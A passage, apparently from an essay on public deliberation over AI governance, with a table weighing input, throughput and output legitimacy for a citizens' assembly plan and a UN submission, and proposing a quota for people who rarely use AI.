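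The task also suits people with little AI experience. They would need to understand what the evaluators test for, but daily chatbot users have no special authority on how much risk to accept.

### What people with little AI experience would gain

The table applies these arguments to Landemore's August plan and the Citizens' Track's submission to the UN.

| Condition | Kind of legitimacy | Met or open? |
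|---|---|---|
| People can take part without using AI | Input | Met by assemblies and local discussions, but not by the chatbot consultation |
| Non-users of every age have a proportionate share of places | Input | Open, since neither document sets a quota for AI use |
| People who are not selected can reject the result | Input | Partly met, where governments hold referendums |
| Members have time and help to learn | Throughput | Met in the climate precedent |
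| Sponsors do not control the questions or the experts | Throughput | Open while the funding is unsettled |
| Companies and governments act on the result | Output | Open, because the result would not be legally binding |

The quota would be the easiest of these to settle, because organisers could ask every volunteer how often they use AI and whether they have internet access at home, then use the answers in the draw.
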